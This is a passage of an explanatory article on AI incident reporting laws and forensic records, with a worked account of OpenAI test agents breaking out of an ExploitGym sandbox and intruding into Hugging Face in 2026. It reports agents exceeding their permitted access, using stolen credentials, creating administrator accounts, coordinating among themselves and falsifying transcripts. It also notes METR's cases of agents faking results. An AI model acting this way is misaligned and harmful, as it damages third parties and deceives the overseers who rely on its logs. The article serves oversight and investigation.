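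All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. They also exempt the summaries that large developers submit, usually every three months, on catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. California's legislature explained that publishing such information could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The public gets an annual report with anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

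New York and Illinois also have public registers, but they list developers rather than models. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires large developers to file their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the state publishes the list without the contact details. Illinois has nearly the same rule. The EU database includes the names and contact details of the people responsible for registering a system, which makes them easier to question and to target with fraudulent emails.

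Illinois comes closest to evaluation inside a company's facility. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copies, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The act gives state officials access to the report "with redactions", so the auditor may see more than the government.

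A developer that redacts a document under the California or Illinois law must explain the redaction and keep the removed text for five years. Neither law requires the developer to file a cryptographic commitment to that text, so a dishonest developer could change it before an investigator asked for it. Publishing a salted hash of the removed text with the redacted document would let the investigator detect the change.

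The reporting duties also cover a limited range of incidents, despite their short deadlines. In California and Illinois, for example, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts by itself as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Neither state's law requires developers to keep job records or agent logs, so the evidence could be gone even if an incident is reported promptly.

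### The case for publicity

Confidentiality makes it harder to notice a regulator that isn't doing its job. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to report an incident. If a regulator has grown too close to the companies it oversees and doesn't act on a serious report, the public may never learn that the report existed. The New York and Illinois laws also charge developers for the cost of running the system. The fees are compulsory, so a company can't withhold them to punish a strict regulator, but an agency that deals mainly with a handful of companies may come to share their views. Illinois's auditors face more direct pressure, because the company they audit chooses them and can replace them the next year.

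McKernon and colleagues point out that registers are ordinary in other risky industries. American regulators keep databases of medical devices and products containing nuclear material, and the EU requires manufacturers to register chemicals. A register also identifies someone to hold responsible, just as a company register names a person who can accept legal papers. To enforce their proposal, McKernon and colleagues would require businesses to check that any frontier model they use is registered. That check would require at least a public yes-or-no lookup, even if the rest of each entry stayed secret.

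Outside researchers find problems that regulators and companies miss. Members of the public exposed the false claims about Reflection-70B because they could compare its weights with those of other models. University researchers, not chip makers, disclosed TEE.fail. Researchers who study agent failures need the prompts, tool results and reasoning behind each incident, so an annual count is of little use to them. The counts are also hard to anonymise when only a few companies are large enough to report. If a state lists five developers and reports one incident at a company with a new robotics model, readers will know which company it was.

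There is a strong case for publishing the fact that a model exists, the outcome of an investigation and the number of cases a regulator declined to pursue. The case is much weaker for job records and customers' conversations, because publishing them could harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. Approved researchers could study those records in a secure room, as they already study tax and medical records in some countries. Findings could become public automatically after two years unless an independent official extended the delay. New York's regulator may not need a new law to publish more, because *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets it consider further publication rules, including rules for information after an incident.

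Companies could also publish the roots they lodge. With salts and dummy entries, a root reveals almost nothing about the jobs beneath it. If a company and a friendly regulator later colluded to replace a root, outsiders who had kept copies could prove it.

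## A worked investigation: the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had a detailed log of what the intruder did but didn't know whose model it was. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know they recorded an intrusion. The two companies connected their evidence on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

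The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they reached it through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They then went to Hugging Face to look for material about the test. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards, was responsible for the rest.

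| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Staff trace an alert to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | | After an outage, staff find an intruder's administrator account in Artifactory and take the service offline |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into production systems; staff shut them out on the 13th | ExploitGym runs continue |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion without knowing its source | |
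| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | A new alert leads staff to ExploitGym again, and they begin to stop it |
| 20 July | Says it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | Discloses its models' role |

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system, apparently built on a tool for security research, that ran from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). The company suggested that the system might have used a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open model without restrictions. It didn't suggest that a developer's own test might be responsible. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

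The log contained more than 17,000 events, and daily totals in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* add up to 17,613. Hugging Face first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the vendors' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of days. It reconstructed the timeline, separated real damage from decoys and listed the credentials the agents had touched.

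The log wasn't enough to identify who was responsible, because the agents used other people's accounts, and tracing those would have led to other victims. Some of the agents' access tokens belonged to Hugging Face users who had accidentally exposed them online. Some of their commands came from a sandbox at the cloud company Modal, rented by a customer whose application the agents had broken into. The agents also stored files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, using a password or key that the account's owner had leaked.

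### How the two investigations met

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer that might have lost data. OpenAI's technical report dates the contact to 17 July, but the timeline OpenAI presented at the Black Hat security conference, reproduced in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists it under 16 July.

An alert about a separate incident led OpenAI to the source of the Hugging Face intrusion. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with Artifactory, and staff traced it to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face compromise. If those agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to find the source of the intrusion.

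While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account, so they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It said its investigation had also found an OpenAI hostname (a machine's network name) and the same Organization 1 account.

These three links differ in strength. Two companies wouldn't find the same long random credentials by coincidence, but the agents had stored some files publicly in that account, so a stranger could have copied the credentials. The shared account has the same weakness. The hostname pointed to OpenAI, though somebody who had broken into OpenAI could also have left it. The transcripts provided much stronger evidence because they recorded agents planning and carrying out the intrusion.

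The companies also disagree about when the agents took over the sandbox at Modal. Hugging Face dates the first command with full administrative control to 04:01 UTC on 9 July, according to Dubach. OpenAI dates the first code that agents ran there to 08:30 and full control to 11:34. The earlier time is plausible because OpenAI's own timeline shows agents sharing instructions for entering the sandbox at 03:32. The difference could matter to an investigator who needed to know which agent got in first, but it doesn't affect who was responsible.

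Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June, for example, staff worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. In early July the agents' messages and other activity overloaded Artifactory, but leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Staff had traced suspicious activity to the right test two weeks before the intrusion, so a lack of records wasn't the main problem.

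### The METR and Redwood review

OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices in late July and August. The investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

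The first transcripts they received could have misled them. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, and a later check found that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for the message board's name.

To test whether the larger set of transcripts was complete, the reviewers chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for another six. If 5% of all messages had come from agents missing from the transcripts, a random sample of 100 would have included at most one such message only about 4% of the time. The result supports the reviewers' view that they had nearly all the agents involved. Some transcripts had gaps, though, so they estimate that they had a little over 90% of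 the activity on the board.

The reviewers also had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent. They worked from moments when an agent saw the current time, for example in a reply from a website. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, the typical error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so estimates for actions far from any known time may be less accurate.

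Names were another difficulty, because the agents chose their own. The reviewers initially thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, then learned it was an agent. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. Nobody outside the group vouched for the keys, so a signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first claimed that name. At least one agent appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

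Wijk and colleagues report that agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

The reviewers couldn't read millions of words in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the evidence. The model made mistakes that the reviewers didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no case of it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

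### Who controlled the review

OpenAI set the review's scope and could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

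Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The review gives its formal period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all its evidence dates from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the days when OpenAI connected the two investigations, and the reviewers had no mandate to check OpenAI's account of those days. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

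A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the review's LessWrong version, praised the authors but objected that their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The reader wanted a neutral body with the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another LessWrong post, criticises OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning.

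The authors acknowledge part of this problem. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their report is still strong evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its agents' role. It is weaker evidence about how well OpenAI responded, which was outside the report's scope.

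### What better records might have changed

Nobody can replay July 2026 with different records, so the judgements below are inferences from the published accounts.

Chip registries, location checks and hardware attestation would probably have made no difference. Nobody doubted where OpenAI's chips were, and the chips could have been running unmodified Nvidia firmware while the agents attacked Hugging Face. Compute accounting would have shown nothing missing either, since the agents used computing time that OpenAI had assigned to a real test.

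Hugging Face saw the agents' commands but not their weights, so a weight hash wouldn't have helped it. On 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but they later found another checkpoint from that family and shut it down on 29 July. An inventory linking every running model to its weight hash and lineage might have revealed that checkpoint sooner.

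Job records had already led staff to ExploitGym, but they didn't show which outside systems the agents had reached. A separate record of outgoing network traffic might have helped, especially after 16 July, when OpenAI knew that autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face over the previous weekend. But the agents sent much of their traffic through other services, so a search for Hugging Face's addresses could have missed many requests. A search of the transcripts would probably have worked better, if anyone had considered whether OpenAI was the source of the attack as well as a possible victim.

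Separate credentials for each agent would probably have been more useful. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential. With individual credentials, staff could have looked up which agent wrote a message instead of searching transcripts millions of words long. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, but parts of the rebuilt service still accepted anonymous requests. Individual credentials would have helped only if Artifactory had refused those requests. They would also have become less reliable once agents gained administrator access, because agents could then create new accounts. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

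Signed agent tokens would not have let Hugging Face identify who was behind the attack. An agent following the rules could have presented a token naming OpenAI, but these agents used stolen credentials through someone else's sandbox. Hugging Face would have seen what looked like an ordinary user without an agent token. Requiring proof of possession for user credentials might have blocked this route into Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have identified the agents.

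A delegation chain inside OpenAI would have linked an agent to the person who launched the test. It wouldn't have shown that this person authorised the attack, because the agents were giving one another assignments. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. Investigators would still have needed OpenAI's logs to show how an approved test turned into an attack on another company.

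Copies of those logs outside the agents' reach might have answered several questions. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents obtained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board but can't rule it out. Hourly hashes stored with another company could have removed that doubt for all but the latest messages. Separate, timestamped records of each action would also have filled gaps and removed the need to estimate times. They would have helped staff trace the attack sooner only if somebody had read them or set up a useful alert.

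Behavioural fingerprints probably wouldn't have identified the main model, because it was unreleased and outsiders had no samples of its behaviour to compare with the log. A test might have found that the commands resembled those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could have given Hugging Face a reason to contact OpenAI but not to accuse it. A watermark wouldn't have helped unless OpenAI had put one in a model it never meant to release and given someone the key.

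A canary would have had a better chance of identifying OpenAI if Hugging Face had planted one before it shut the agents out, and if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' conversations. The stolen credentials could have served the same purpose without preparation. Once Hugging Face had replaced them, it could have sent the old ones to developers at little risk and asked them to check their logs. That might have identified OpenAI by 17 July, when the company was already in touch about the incident.

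Better access rules would have changed the review more than they would have changed the tracing. If OpenAI had filed commitments to its transcripts, the reviewers could have checked them for later changes. An independent official could also have chosen the reviewers, set the scope and decided which redactions were justified. OpenAI could still have asked to protect its trade secrets, but it wouldn't have had the final say over an investigation of its own conduct.

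Tracing the intrusion would have been harder if the operator had wanted to hide. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, admitted its role the next day and gave outsiders access to transcripts. A criminal group running an open model on its own machines would have done none of this, and Hugging Face might still have only its half of the evidence. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

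### Anthropic's incidents

AI models also entered other companies' systems during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

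Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by its Claude models. The first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which may have prompted Anthropic to look back through its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

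Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. That probably made its models' actions easier to trace than those of OpenAI's agents, because an investigator could trust the transcripts more. But accurate transcripts don't ensure that a company notices an intrusion, because a real company's system can look like part of the exercise to anyone who believes the test is isolated. Routinely comparing the addresses a model contacted with those it was allowed to contact would catch that mistake.
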